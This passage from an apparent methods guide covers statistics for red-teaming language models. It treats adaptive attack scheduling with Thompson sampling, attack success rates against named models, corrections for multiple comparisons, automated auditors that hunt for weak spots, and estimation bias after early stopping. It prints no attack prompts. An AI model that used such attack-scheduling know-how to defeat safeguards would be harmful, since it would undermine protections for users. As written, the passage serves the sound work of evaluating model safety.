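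The error guarantee also differs from that of best-arm identification. Bratton, Parmar and colleagues (2016), in *Type I error rates of multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials*, distinguish the chance of recommending a particular ineffective treatment from the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of recommending at least one. Researchers can control the family-wise rate by setting the boundaries for all treatments and looks together. *A multi-stage drop-the-losers design for multi-arm clinical trials* describes one such method, a multi-stage extension of Dunnett's test, which is a standard way to compare several treatments with one control. The trial can then support the claim that a replacement is better than the current safeguard. It may also find that two replacements are better than the safeguard without establishing which of the two is best.

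Like other group sequential designs, these trials often need a larger maximum sample, which is a problem for anyone who must request funding in advance. *A Multi‐Stage Drop‐the‐Loser Design With Superiority Boundaries* explains that researchers developed drop-the-loser designs to address this. These designs reduce the maximum sample by removing a fixed number of treatments at each interim analysis, much as sequential halving does. But ranking the treatments against one another complicates the error calculation. *Multi-arm multi-stage (MAMS) randomised selection designs* uses simulation to calculate the family-wise error rate for flexible selection rules.

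### PULSE and selection among many models

With hundreds of candidate models, even a short first round is expensive. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) reduces the cost with PULSE, a method that predicts a model's results on questions it has not yet answered.

PULSE builds on UCB-E, a fixed-budget method from Audibert and colleagues' 2010 paper. UCB-E always tests the option with the highest value of

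observed rate + √(a / number of attempts so far)

The second term favors options with few attempts, and increasing a leads to more exploration. If a is too small, an option with unlucky early results may never be tried again. The best value of a depends on H, which the evaluator doesn't know.

To make its predictions, PULSE describes each model and each question with a short list of numbers, learned from earlier results. Combining the two lists gives the model's predicted chance of answering the question correctly. PULSE then estimates the model's score on all n questions as

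(1/n) × [known scores + λ × predicted scores + (s − λŝ)/π]

The first term sums over the questions the model has answered, and the second over those it has not. In the last term, s is the actual score on a newly drawn question, ŝ is the predicted score, and π is the probability of drawing that question. The weight λ ranges from 0, which ignores the predictions, to 1. As in Wu and colleagues' estimator for a single model, the last term keeps the estimate unbiased even when the predictions are wrong. PULSE calculates the estimate each time it tests the model and averages the results.

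At the best λ, predictions reduce the variance of the estimate by at least the square of the correlation between predicted and actual scores, so a correlation of 0.6 reduces the variance by at least 36%. The method chooses λ from past results only.

Tolochinsky and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that PULSE names the best model within its budget. The bound holds even though the method chooses models adaptively, never repeats a question for the same model, and keeps updating its predictions. However, it requires *a* to be below a value that depends on the unknown *H*, and it is too loose to guarantee anything at the budgets in their experiments. The evidence for PULSE is therefore its measured performance.

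The experiments used existing results for 2,200 test models on each of two sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. For the main comparisons, the researchers chose groups of 1,000 models in which the best two were about one, two or three points apart. They ran each method 500 times. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to identify the best model 95% of the time. A version that treated the predictions as real results did worse than UCB-E without predictions.

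PULSE learned its description of each question from thousands of older models' answers, so it has the same drawback for red teaming as Wu and colleagues' method. A developer who runs the same goals against every new version could gradually build a smaller record.

When human review costs more than running the models, the evaluator can collect fewer labels instead. The method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) first collects every model's response to every query, so it saves no model calls. It then asks people to label the queries on which the models most likely to be best differ most in their responses. If two models respond in the same way, a label can't show which is better. In tests with 156 models and 23 datasets, the method needed up to 81.8% fewer labels than the best alternative to identify the top model.

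### Bandits that seek successes

Many adaptive methods instead aim to collect as many successes as possible during testing. Thompson sampling, a common one, keeps a probability distribution over each attack's success rate, based on the results so far. Before each attempt, it draws one rate at random from each distribution and runs the attack with the highest draw. Attacks that succeed more often get more attempts, while those with uncertain success rates are still tried occasionally.

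Dropping cells suits an evaluator who wants to find failures quickly. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested Thompson sampling with a library of 30 attacks. It allowed up to five attempts per goal and stopped at the first success. It measured the share of goals achieved within one, three and five attempts, and the average number of attempts per goal, counting a failed goal as five.

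Without past results to learn from, trying attacks in random order against GPT-5.2 succeeded on 5% of goals at the first attempt and 19% within five, while Thompson sampling succeeded on 40% and 64%. When past success rates were available, trying the attacks in order of those rates succeeded on 36% at the first attempt and 77% within five, almost as well as Thompson sampling (43% and 78%). Against another model, this fixed order did better than Thompson sampling at the first attempt (92% versus 86%). Learning during the test therefore helps most when past results are missing or out of date.

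The same behavior makes a comparison worse. A method designed to collect successes counts every attempt with the second-best attack as a loss, but identifying the best attack requires those attempts. Shahrampour and colleagues cite a proof that the better a method is at collecting successes, the more slowly its chance of naming the wrong option can fall. With the best success-seeking methods, that chance falls only as a power of the number of attempts, while with a good identification method it falls exponentially.

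Success-seeking methods collect very little data on weak attacks and resistant models. In the long run, the number of attempts a good method gives an inferior option grows only with the logarithm of the total. In the example with eight attacks, the standard formula gives the attack with a 5% success rate about 40 of the 2,400 attempts. Two successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 17%. If the options are models, the most resistant one gets the fewest attempts, so the evaluator has the least evidence about the model they most want to call safe. Sequential halving also gives weak options less data, but the evaluator sets the minimum in advance.

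Stopping at the first success also skews the comparison between attacks, because later attacks are tried only on the goals that earlier ones failed to achieve. Suppose two attacks would each succeed on the same 40 of 100 goals. The attack tried first gets 40 successes in 100 attempts, and the other gets none in 60, although they are equally strong.

Thompson sampling's results also depend on the order of the goals. In the scheduling study, its success rate within five attempts varied by two to eight points across five orderings of the same goals. Attack success rates could differ by that much between two equally resistant models if the evaluator ran the goals in a different order for each. An evaluator can use Thompson sampling on one set of goals to find promising attacks, then compare those attacks on a separate set with a planned allocation.

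## Controlling false claims across many comparisons

If the example's four models were equally resistant to every attack and the grid's 36 comparisons between them were independent, testing each one at α = 0.05 would produce at least one false difference with probability

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%

This figure is somewhat lower in practice because the tests overlap. For example, comparing A with B and comparing A with C both use A's results. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. The six tests produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% for six independent tests. With six such groups of tests, one per attack, the chance of at least one false difference would still be about 72% if the groups were independent.

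### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of making at least one false claim in a set of comparisons. The simplest way to keep it at or below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold α by the number of tests. With 36 tests, each p-value has to fall below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The FWER can't exceed the sum of the separate tests' chances of a false claim, which is at most 5%, however the tests are correlated.

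The stricter threshold raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.20. Distinguishing 30% from 20% with 80% power then takes about 604 goals per cell instead of 291, and the whole grid costs about $41,700 instead of $20,100. Each further comparison adds fewer goals than the one before. Six tests would need about 448 goals per cell, and 360 tests about 800. If the evaluator wants all 36 confidence intervals to contain the true differences at once with 95% probability, each interval must be about 63% wider.

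The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of claims made that are false. Zeevi, Astashenko and Benjamini (2020) explain in *Ignored evident multiplicity harms replicability* that two false discoveries are bearable among 50 but not among four. An evaluator who controls the FDR at 5% accepts that a long list of claims will probably contain a few errors.

Controlling the FWER suits a small set of claims that each determine a decision, such as which of two safeguards to release. Controlling the FDR suits a long list of suspected weaknesses that engineers will investigate anyway, where a false entry wastes an afternoon and an overlooked weakness may reach users. The two rates are the same when no real differences exist, because any claim is then false. *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (Molloy, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that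 in medical trials the two rates remain similar with up to three treatments, and that the FDR becomes more lenient with about five or more.

The choice between FDR and FWER control can decide whether a finding remains significant. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models anticipate users' needs, examined 36 correlations between benchmark scores. Three of one measure's six correlations with existing benchmarks were significant. All three remained significant under FDR control, but none did under FWER control. The data covered only 16 models, so the FWER result doesn't show that the correlations are absent.

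### One set of p-values, several procedures

Suppose the evaluator compares models A and B under each of the six attacks. The next table gives the discordant pairs, with the goals on which only A failed listed first. Attack 2 used 30 goals, and the others used 200 each. The p-values come from the exact McNemar test, because the normal approximation is least reliable at strict thresholds.

| Attack | Discordant pairs | p-value | Holm's threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
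|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18–0 | below 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 1 | 14–2 | 0.0042 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 16–4 | 0.0118 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 22–9 | 0.0294 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 6 | 21–9 | 0.0428 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 4 | 0–0 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, the evaluator would declare five differences. Bonferroni's threshold for six tests is 0.0083, which leaves only attacks 2 and 1.

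Holm's procedure controls the same error rate and never makes fewer claims. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here attack 3 passes and attack 5 doesn't, so the evaluator makes three claims. To see why the error rate stays within 5%, suppose that three of the six null hypotheses are true. When Holm's procedure reaches the first of them, at least three hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

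Holm's procedure is a special case of closed testing, which *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* also uses. The evaluator tests every group of null hypotheses at the 5% level to see whether all of them could be true together, and claims a difference only after rejecting every group that contains its null hypothesis. With three hypotheses, a claim about the first requires rejecting it alone, with the second, with the third, and with both. Any false claim would require rejecting the group of all the true null hypotheses. That is a single test at 5%, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of groups.

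In the example, the group of attacks 4, 5 and 6 blocks a claim about attack 5 because the group's smallest p-value, 0.0294, is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0167 for three tests. A more powerful test of each group can yield more claims. Some procedures, such as Romano and Wolf's, estimate the correlation between tests by resampling the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven strategies, including these.

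Fixed-order testing doesn't divide α. The evaluator ranks the comparisons before seeing any data, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first that fails. A false claim is possible only if the first true null hypothesis in the order produces a p-value below 0.05. If the evaluator tests the attacks in numerical order, attacks 1, 2 and 3 pass, attack 4 fails, and attacks 5 and 6 can't support a claim whatever their p-values. Putting attack 4 last would have allowed five claims. The method suits an evaluator who knows which claims matter most. It can also save queries. Running the attacks one after another and stopping at attack 4 would save $3,200 on attacks 5 and 6.

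The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure controls the FDR. Each p-value in the sorted list has a threshold equal to its rank times 0.05/6. The evaluator finds the last p-value that is below its threshold, then claims that difference and all those above it in the list. In the table, that p-value belongs to attack 5, which ranks fourth, so the evaluator claims four differences.

Mandujano Reyes applied such corrections to real results for six small language models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. Under another reasonable analysis, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. A ranking that depends on such a pair is not secure under either analysis.

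### Which comparisons belong together

Some statisticians object to joint corrections. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) recounts that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman declared in 1990 that no adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons. Rubin (2024) makes the argument precise in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*. Testing 36 hypotheses raises the chance of at least one error, but each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive if its own null hypothesis is true. A claim that "B resists attack 1 better than A" rests on one test, so the other 35 do not affect its error rate. The correction is necessary for the claim that B resists *at least one* attack better, because any of several tests could support it. On this view, an evaluator who corrects for the whole grid but makes separate claims loses power for no benefit.

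Zeevi and colleagues reply that researchers seldom report separate results evenly and instead highlight the significant ones. A p-value picked for being small no longer has its usual meaning. One psychology study they discuss allowed 140 comparisons and reported six p-values, all below 0.05. If no effects existed, about seven of the 140 would have been significant by chance. Two attempts to replicate the study failed.

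They also examined 88 published psychology results that other teams had tried to replicate. After an FDR correction for all the tests evident in each paper, 67 results remained significant, and 31 of those replicated. Only one of the 21 results that lost significance replicated. This supports stricter standards, but a correction mostly removes the results with the largest p-values, so a lower significance threshold for every result might have worked nearly as well.

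*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) answers the point about selection by arguing that a researcher who picks one result usually makes a claim about that result alone, not about the set it came from. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the error rate should describe a single test or the process that brought a result to the reader's attention.

*Dealing with multiple testing* uses a cancer drug study that measured many outcomes to illustrate the difficulty. If another research group asks for the data because it is interested in only one of those outcomes, it seems to need no correction, since it has a single question. But if the original researchers had sought out whichever group studied their most significant outcome, the correction would be necessary, even though the data are the same.

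Medical practice is divided too. Molloy and colleagues cite a review in which 49% of trials with several treatments reported a correction. They favor correcting when the claims are conceptually related. If a company tests three doses of a drug and could call the drug effective if any one dose works, it has three chances to make the same false claim. Drugs that work in different ways raise separate questions, as they would in separate trials. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* notes in reply that researchers usually report such a trial in one paper and interpret its treatments relative to one another.

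In red teaming, three settings of one safeguard resemble three doses of one drug. A developer who would release whichever setting beats the current safeguard should correct for all three comparisons. A developer who states before testing that the only question is whether B resists attack 1 better than A needs no correction, even if other teams use the rest of the grid. An evaluator who looks through all 36 comparisons and reports the significant ones as headline results does need a correction.

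The claim that B resists *every* attack better than A also needs no correction, because it requires all six tests to be significant at 5%. That requirement makes the claim hard to establish. If every difference is real and the tests are independent with 80% power each, all six will be significant only about 26% of the time.

The evaluator has to fix the grouping in advance, whatever it is, and count every comparison made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine older models and highlights the eight pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. It corrects for all 36 pairs because the ranking implies a comparison between every pair. After this correction, three of the eight gaps are not significant. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups its tests by the claims they support, with 16 main tests in one family and 24 robustness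 checks on an earlier claim in another.

### Repeated looks at many comparisons

An evaluator who stops early and tests many differences has two sources of false positives. A simple way to handle them separately is to divide the total α among the comparisons and use a rule for each one that controls its error rate over all looks at the data.

For planned looks, this means setting each comparison's boundary for an error rate of 0.14% instead of 5%. In the earlier comparison of 30% with 20%, testing stopped at the third of five looks with a z of 2.70. With 36 comparisons, the O'Brien–Fleming critical value at that look is about 4.1, so testing would continue. For a betting test with the direction fixed in advance, the wealth required rises from 20 to 36/0.05 = 720, or to 1,440 if either model might be the weaker. If the stake is 40% and 70% of discordant pairs go against one model, a test that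 allows for either direction would need about 88 discordant pairs on average, compared with 45 for a single comparison.

The shares can be unequal. For example, the evaluator could reserve 2.5% for the most important comparison and split the rest among the others. Holm's procedure also works with betting tests. Once one comparison reaches 720, the threshold for the other 35 drops to 700, and it falls to 120 when six remain.

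*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023), an early method for comparing AI systems, combines stopping rules with a step-down correction like Holm's. It is designed for agents that learn by trial and error, where every result requires a new training run. Mathieu and colleagues surveyed 18 papers from a 2022 conference and found that 11 used only three to five runs per agent.

After each round of testing, AdaStop calculates the gap between every pair of agents still being compared. It then shuffles the scores between agents thousands of times and records the largest gap from each shuffle. If the largest real gap exceeds nearly all of these, AdaStop marks that pair as different, removes it and repeats the test on the remaining pairs. Because the same shuffles apply to all pairs, the threshold accounts for the correlation between them. The chance of making any false claim, over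 all pairs and rounds, is at most α.

On existing results for two agents, AdaStop reached 82% power with about 12 scores per agent on average, while ordinary fixed tests needed 15 for 80% power. Most of the runs went to pairs that performed alike, because those pairs used the whole budget.

AdaStop's guarantee covers the claim that two agents' scores have different distributions, which can be true even when their averages are equal. In the hardest simulation, where the averages were equal but one agent occasionally scored very high, AdaStop declared a difference about 20% of the time. This distinction matters less in red teaming, because the success rate fully describes independent attempts that can only succeed or fail. The guarantee also doesn't cover which agent is better. An evaluator who runs both models on the same goals would have to shuffle results within each goal to keep the pairing.

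*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, a paper of September 2026, reduces the price of dividing α when several differences are real. It uses closed testing and combines the betting wealth within each group of hypotheses. For a group of two, with wealth W₁ and W₂, the default combination is

0.414 × (W₁ + W₂) + 0.172 × W₁ × W₂

If both null hypotheses are true and the data are independent, this combination averages 1, so it is also a fair bet. Suppose both comparisons reach a wealth of 12. The combination is then about 35, which exceeds 20, so the evaluator can claim that at least one difference is real without knowing which. Once both reach 20, the evaluator can claim both, whereas Bonferroni would require 40 each. If only one difference is real and the other comparison's wealth has fallen to 0.5, the evaluator still needs a wealth of about 40 to claim the real one. Pooling therefore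 helps most when many differences are real.

The paper tested this on two pairs of older language models, comparing each pair on ten categories of sentence-completion questions. For one pair, the pooled method found improvements in nine of the ten categories, while betting tests with a Bonferroni correction found improvements in four. Nobody knows which categories truly improved, so the extra findings can't be checked directly, but the method kept its error rate within the limit in simulations.

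An evaluator can multiply the wealth from several comparisons only if their data are independent. Comparisons of A and B across ten types of harm could be combined this way, since each type has its own goals. In the example's grid, all the models and attacks are tested on the same 200 goals, so the product could overstate the evidence. The plain average of the wealth is still valid, but it grows more slowly than the product when several differences are real.

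### The e-BH rule for overlapping cells

Overlapping data within a grid can also break the BH procedure's guarantee, which requires a form of positive dependence between the tests (*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, 2025). For example, if B happens to fail often on the chosen goals, A and C both look better against B, but B looks worse against D. Adaptive sampling adds further dependence, because results in one cell affect how much data another receives. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), the FDR can exceed its target by a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of tests. For 36 tests, a 5% target could become nearly 20%, although only in contrived cases.

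Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, solved this with a version of the procedure, called e-BH, that works under any dependence. It uses e-values, such as the final wealth from betting tests, instead of p-values. With K comparisons, the evaluator sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (k × α)

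The evaluator then claims the top k differences. The next table applies this rule to the same discordant pairs, with a target FDR of 10%. In each comparison, the evaluator staked 40% of current wealth and bet in advance that A was the weaker model.

| Attack | Discordant pairs | E-value | Threshold, 60/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18–0 | 427 | 60 |
| 1 | 14–2 | 40.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 16–4 | 28.2 | 20 |
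| 5 | 22–9 | 16.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 21–9 | 11.8 | 12 |
| 4 | 0–0 | 1 | 10 |

Attack 5 is the last to meet its threshold, so the evaluator claims four differences. If attack 1's e-value had been 29, below its threshold of 30, the evaluator would still claim a difference for attack 1, because attack 5 ranks lower and meets its threshold.

*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) presents the short proof step by step. When the evaluator makes k claims, each claimed e-value is at least K/(kα). Each false claim adds 1/k to the share of false claims, and 1/k is at most α/K times that claim's e-value. The e-value of a true null hypothesis averages at most 1, so each comparison adds at most α/K to the expected share of false claims. Averages add whether or not the e-values are correlated, so the expected share across all K comparisons is at most α.

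This protection reduces power. At a target of 5%, the thresholds double and an evaluator using e-BH can claim a difference only for attack 2, while BH allowed four claims from the same pairs. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH often achieves an FDR far below its target, so evaluators miss real differences they could have claimed. Wang and Ramdas also say that p-values will often be more powerful when their assumptions hold. For a fixed grid with no early stopping, an evaluator may reasonably prefer BH.

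Each e-value must also come from bets that are fair given everything the evaluator has already seen, including results in other cells. Suppose the comparison of A with C has already shown that attack 1 fails against A on goal 150. If the attack is then tried against B on that goal, the only possible discordant result is a success against B. An evaluator who used this knowledge to choose the stake, or to decide whether to test B, would no longer be making a fair bet. Fixing the stakes and the list of models for each goal before seeing any result on it prevents this.

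### Searching for patterns of weakness

Comparisons are harder to count when the evaluator forms new hypotheses during testing, as automated auditors now routinely do. An AI model queries the target, finds something odd and reports a pattern, such as the target complying more often in a certain language. That pattern may be a coincidence, even though a single successful attack is enough to prove that the failure can happen.

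In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how often such reports are wrong. They gave AI auditors five harmless tasks, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, then retested every reported pattern with 100 new queries. Existing search methods, which relied on the auditor's judgment instead of a statistical test, had false discovery rates of about 0.4 to 0.95.

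Adding e-BH brought the FDR down to around the target of 0.1. The auditor used half the queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them on new data, and e-BH chose which patterns to report. On average, this found 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. On one image task, about when a model draws right-handed people, the measured FDR was still 0.2 to 0.3 for three of the five search methods, possibly because some patterns were too vague to test properly.

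Part of the lost power comes from fixing K, the number of hypotheses, before the search. An auditor who allows for 100 hypotheses but tests only 40 faces thresholds 2.5 times higher than 40 hypotheses would require. Setting K to the number actually tested can raise the error rate. Suppose every null hypothesis is true and the target is 10%. The auditor places a bet that pays $10 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. If it pays, the auditor stops with K = 1, for which an e-value of 10 is enough. If it doesn't, the auditor tests a second hypothesis with a bet that pays $20 with probability 5%, which is enough for K = 2. The chance of a false claim is 10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5%, which exceeds the target because the auditor stops at K = 1 only when the first bet pays.

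Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the actual number of hypotheses but limits how the search can respond to the evidence:

- The search stops querying a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a ceiling, set at 50 in the main experiments, or after a set number of rounds, which was three.
- When choosing what to test next, the search sees only which broad range each e-value falls in, never the exact value or the target's answers.

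The second restriction prevents the exact size of an e-value from influencing how many hypotheses the auditor tests. Among hypotheses in the same range, a lucky one can't make the search stop sooner than an unlucky one. The ranges themselves still reveal something, mainly when a true null hypothesis reaches the ceiling by luck. The ceiling and the limit on rounds make that rare, and the formula for the error rate adds its probability:

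FDR ≤ α × E + K_max × P

Here E is the largest average e-value of a true null hypothesis that has stayed below the ceiling, P is the chance that one reaches it, and K_max is the maximum number of hypotheses the budget allows. With typical settings and α = 0.05, the bound ranges from 4.6% to 11%, so the auditor may have to run e-BH at a stricter level. The experiments used a tighter guarantee calculated after each run, which Madras and colleagues expect to hold about 97% of the time. Both guarantees assume that the target's answer depends only on the current query, which would be false for a model that remembers earlier conversations.

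DISCO averaged 7.1 true discoveries per run on text tasks and 6.9 on image tasks, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 for a similar method that fixed K in advance. The best of the older methods with e-BH added averaged 3.0 and 2.7. DISCO's measured FDR was about 1% or less, well under the target, so there may be room to increase its power. A simpler rule, which reported any pattern whose e-value reached 10, did about as well on text tasks and also made few errors. But it has no FDR guarantee, and its FDR exceeded the target in simulations where real patterns were rare.

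Hiding the answers from the search did not seem to hurt it. On text tasks, the restricted version of DISCO made 8.9 true discoveries per run, compared with 5.3 for a version that could see exact e-values and answers in return for a looser guarantee. Madras and colleagues did not test red-team attacks, which may depend more on reading the target's replies than a search for long recipes does.

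## Estimating rates after adaptive sampling, and guarding against drift

Stopping rules and corrections for multiple comparisons limit how often an evaluator declares a difference that does not exist. But even when the test is valid, the reported success rates can be too high.

### Bias from stopping early

Suppose a policy allows an attack success rate of at most 10%, and an evaluator tests one attack against one model in two stages. If at least four of the first 10 attempts succeed, the evaluator stops and declares the limit exceeded. Otherwise, the evaluator makes 10 more attempts and declares the limit exceeded if at least five of all 20 succeeded. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of a false declaration is 4.7%, so the test is valid at α = 0.05.

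Now suppose the true rate is 20%. The first ten attempts then produce the following results:

| Successes in the first 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10.7% | 26.8% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 8.8% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

The evaluator stops early in 12.1% of runs. Those runs have 4.33 successes on average, so their average estimate is 43%. In the other 87.9%, the first ten attempts contain 1.68 successes on average. The next ten add two more, which gives an average estimate of 3.68/20, or 18.4%. Over all runs, the average is

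0.121 × 43.3% + 0.879 × 18.4% = 21.4%

A run with unusually many early successes stops before further attempts can lower its estimated rate, while a run with unusually few continues and its estimate rises towards 20%. The bias across all runs is only 1.4 points, but estimates from runs that stop early are about 23 points too high on average.

The bias comes from giving short runs the same weight as long ones. A thousand such runs would produce about 3,758 successes in 18,791 attempts, which is 20%. If several runs estimate the same rate, the evaluator can therefore divide their total successes by their total attempts. Leaving out the runs that stopped early would make the estimate too low, because the rest average 18.4%. Medical researchers disagree about whether to exclude early-stopped trials when they combine results. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei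 and colleagues, 2022) cites studies that attribute inflated results to early-stopped trials, and another that found a larger bias from excluding them.

Robertson and colleagues also simulated a two-look trial based on a real trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness. With a true difference of 14 points between the groups, the average estimate was 14.4 points. The average was 19.7 points in the trials that stopped early and 11.3 in those that continued.

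### Bias from picking the strongest attack

Suppose six attacks each have a true success rate of 20% against a model, and the evaluator makes 50 attempts with each. Each observed rate has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or 5.7 points. The largest of six independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest observed rate will average

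20% + 1.27 × 5.7 points ≈ 27%

With 200 attempts per attack, the excess falls from about 7 points to 3.6. It is also smaller if all the attacks are tested on the same goals, because a set of goals that happens to be easy then raises all six rates together.

This bias can distort a comparison of each model's strongest attack even in a fixed balanced grid. Suppose that against model A, one attack has a true rate of 20% and the other five have rates of 2%. The weak attacks almost never have a higher observed rate than the strong one, so A's highest observed rate averages 20%. If all six attacks have a true rate of 20% against model B, its highest observed rate averages 27%. B looks 7 points more vulnerable, although the strongest attack on each model has the same true rate. Robertson and colleagues report the same pattern in trials that drop treatments, where the bias tends to be largest when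 the treatments are equally good and minimal when one is clearly best.

FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, warns that selection inflates estimates of the main outcome even when researchers select on a different outcome that predicts it. So an evaluator who picks an attack using an automatic judge's verdicts, then estimates its success rate from human review of the same attempts, will still tend to overestimate that rate.

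### Bias from seeking successes

Methods such as Thompson sampling, which send more attempts to attacks that have done well so far, usually bias the observed rates downwards. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a broad class of methods and gives an example with only three attempts. In its example, the evaluator tries two attacks once each, then repeats whichever did better, or attack 1 if they tied.

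Suppose both attacks have a true rate of 20%. Attack 2 gets a second attempt only if it succeeded and attack 1 failed, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. In those cases, the extra attempt lowers attack 2's average observed rate from 100% to 60%. If attack 2 fails at first, it never gets another attempt that could raise its rate. Its expected observed rate is therefore 20% − 0.16 × 40 points, or 13.6%. Attack 1, which wins ties, has an expected observed rate of 18.4%.

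The same thing happens in longer runs, though the effect is smaller, and it makes models look safer than they are. An attack with a lucky start gets more attempts, which bring its estimated rate back down, while one with an unlucky start gets fewer, so its estimate stays too low.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, consider the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, because its result covers only an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. They prove that seeking successes pushes observed rates down, while stopping on success or choosing the most successful option pushes them up. For a cell named in advance, the bias is

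−(covariance of observed rate and number of attempts) / (average number of attempts)

In the two-stage test, runs with high observed rates tend to be short. The covariance between the observed rate and the number of attempts is −0.265, and the average number of attempts is 18.8, so the bias is +1.4 points, as before. Under success-seeking allocation, runs with high observed rates tend to have more attempts, so the bias is negative.

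When an evaluator uses all three kinds of adaptation, the net bias could be upward or downward. Shin and colleagues showed that for one best-arm method, lil'UCB, the observed rate of the option it names as best is always biased upward. The method favors options that look good, stops when one option has had a set multiple of the attempts given to all the others combined, and names that option.

They also simulated a test that alternates between two options and stops once the first is far enough ahead. The first option's average was too high and the second's too low, which widened the reported gap. An evaluator who stops as soon as model A looks clearly weaker than model B would overstate the gap in the same way.

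### Intervals that account for stopping

The simplest correction is the repeated confidence interval. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the set of differences that the sequential test would not reject at the current look. To compute it, the evaluator replaces 1.96 in the ordinary formula with the critical value for that look.

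In the earlier comparison of 30% with 20%, testing stopped at the third look with an observed gap of 12.2 points. The ordinary interval runs from 3.4 to 21.0 points. With the critical value of 2.63, the repeated interval runs from 0.4 to 24.0. The repeated interval excludes zero, which is consistent with declaring a difference, but the true gap could be very small.

In *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II*, Robertson, Burnett and colleagues (2024) compared several 95% confidence intervals by simulating the cannabis trial. About 31% of the simulated trials stopped early.

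| Interval | Contains the truth, all trials | Contains the truth, early stops | Average width, early stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 90.7% | 22.5 points |
| Exact | 95.2% | 93.0% | 23.4 points |
| Repeated | 97.3% | 99.5% | 33.4 points |
| Conditional | 95.4% | 97.0% | 67.3 points |
| Restricted conditional | 95.4% | 97.0% | 24.2 points |

The exact interval is built by counting earlier stops as stronger evidence, and it is correct on average over all trials. The conditional interval is meant to be correct among trials that stopped at the same look, but it is so wide that it included zero in 82% of the early-stopped trials, even though a difference had been declared in every one. The restricted version of the conditional interval excludes values that would have made stopping at that look very unlikely. It performed well here but requires specialist software.

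For most red-team comparisons, the repeated interval is a sensible default because it is easy to compute and always agrees with the test. A confidence sequence serves the same purpose when the evaluator may stop after any attempt. Medical researchers rarely make such corrections. Robertson and colleagues cite a review of 425 articles on two-stage trials in which only 2% reported an adjusted interval.

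### Corrected estimates

An evaluator who has to report a single figure can use a median-unbiased estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. It is the value of the true difference that would give a 50% chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, counting earlier stops as more extreme.

In Robertson and colleagues' simulation with a true difference of 14 points, the ordinary estimate averaged 14.4 points and the median-unbiased estimate averaged 14.2. Both had a standard error of 5.4 points, so the correction did not reduce precision.

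However, for a run that stops at the first look, the median-unbiased estimate is the same as the ordinary one. Such corrections work by lowering the estimates from runs that continue. In the two-stage test of a 10% limit, lowering the average estimate for continuing runs from 18.4% to 16.8% makes the estimate exactly unbiased overall. Runs that stop early still average 43%, so the correction is little help to an evaluator who has stopped early.

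Conditional estimates correct for the stage at which the run ended, but they are less precise. Among simulated trials that continued to the second stage, one such estimate was unbiased and had a standard error of 7.1 points. An estimate that used only the second-stage data was also unbiased, but its standard error was 11.1 points.

The choice of estimate matters most when the first-stage result is close to the boundary, as it was in the real cannabis trial. The ordinary estimate of the difference was 13.7 points, the median-unbiased estimate 13.4, the conditional estimate 17.2 and the second-stage estimate 11.4. An evaluator who chose among these after seeing them could report a difference as small as 11.4 points or as large as 17.2. Robertson and colleagues therefore recommend naming one main corrected estimate in advance and reporting it beside the ordinary one.

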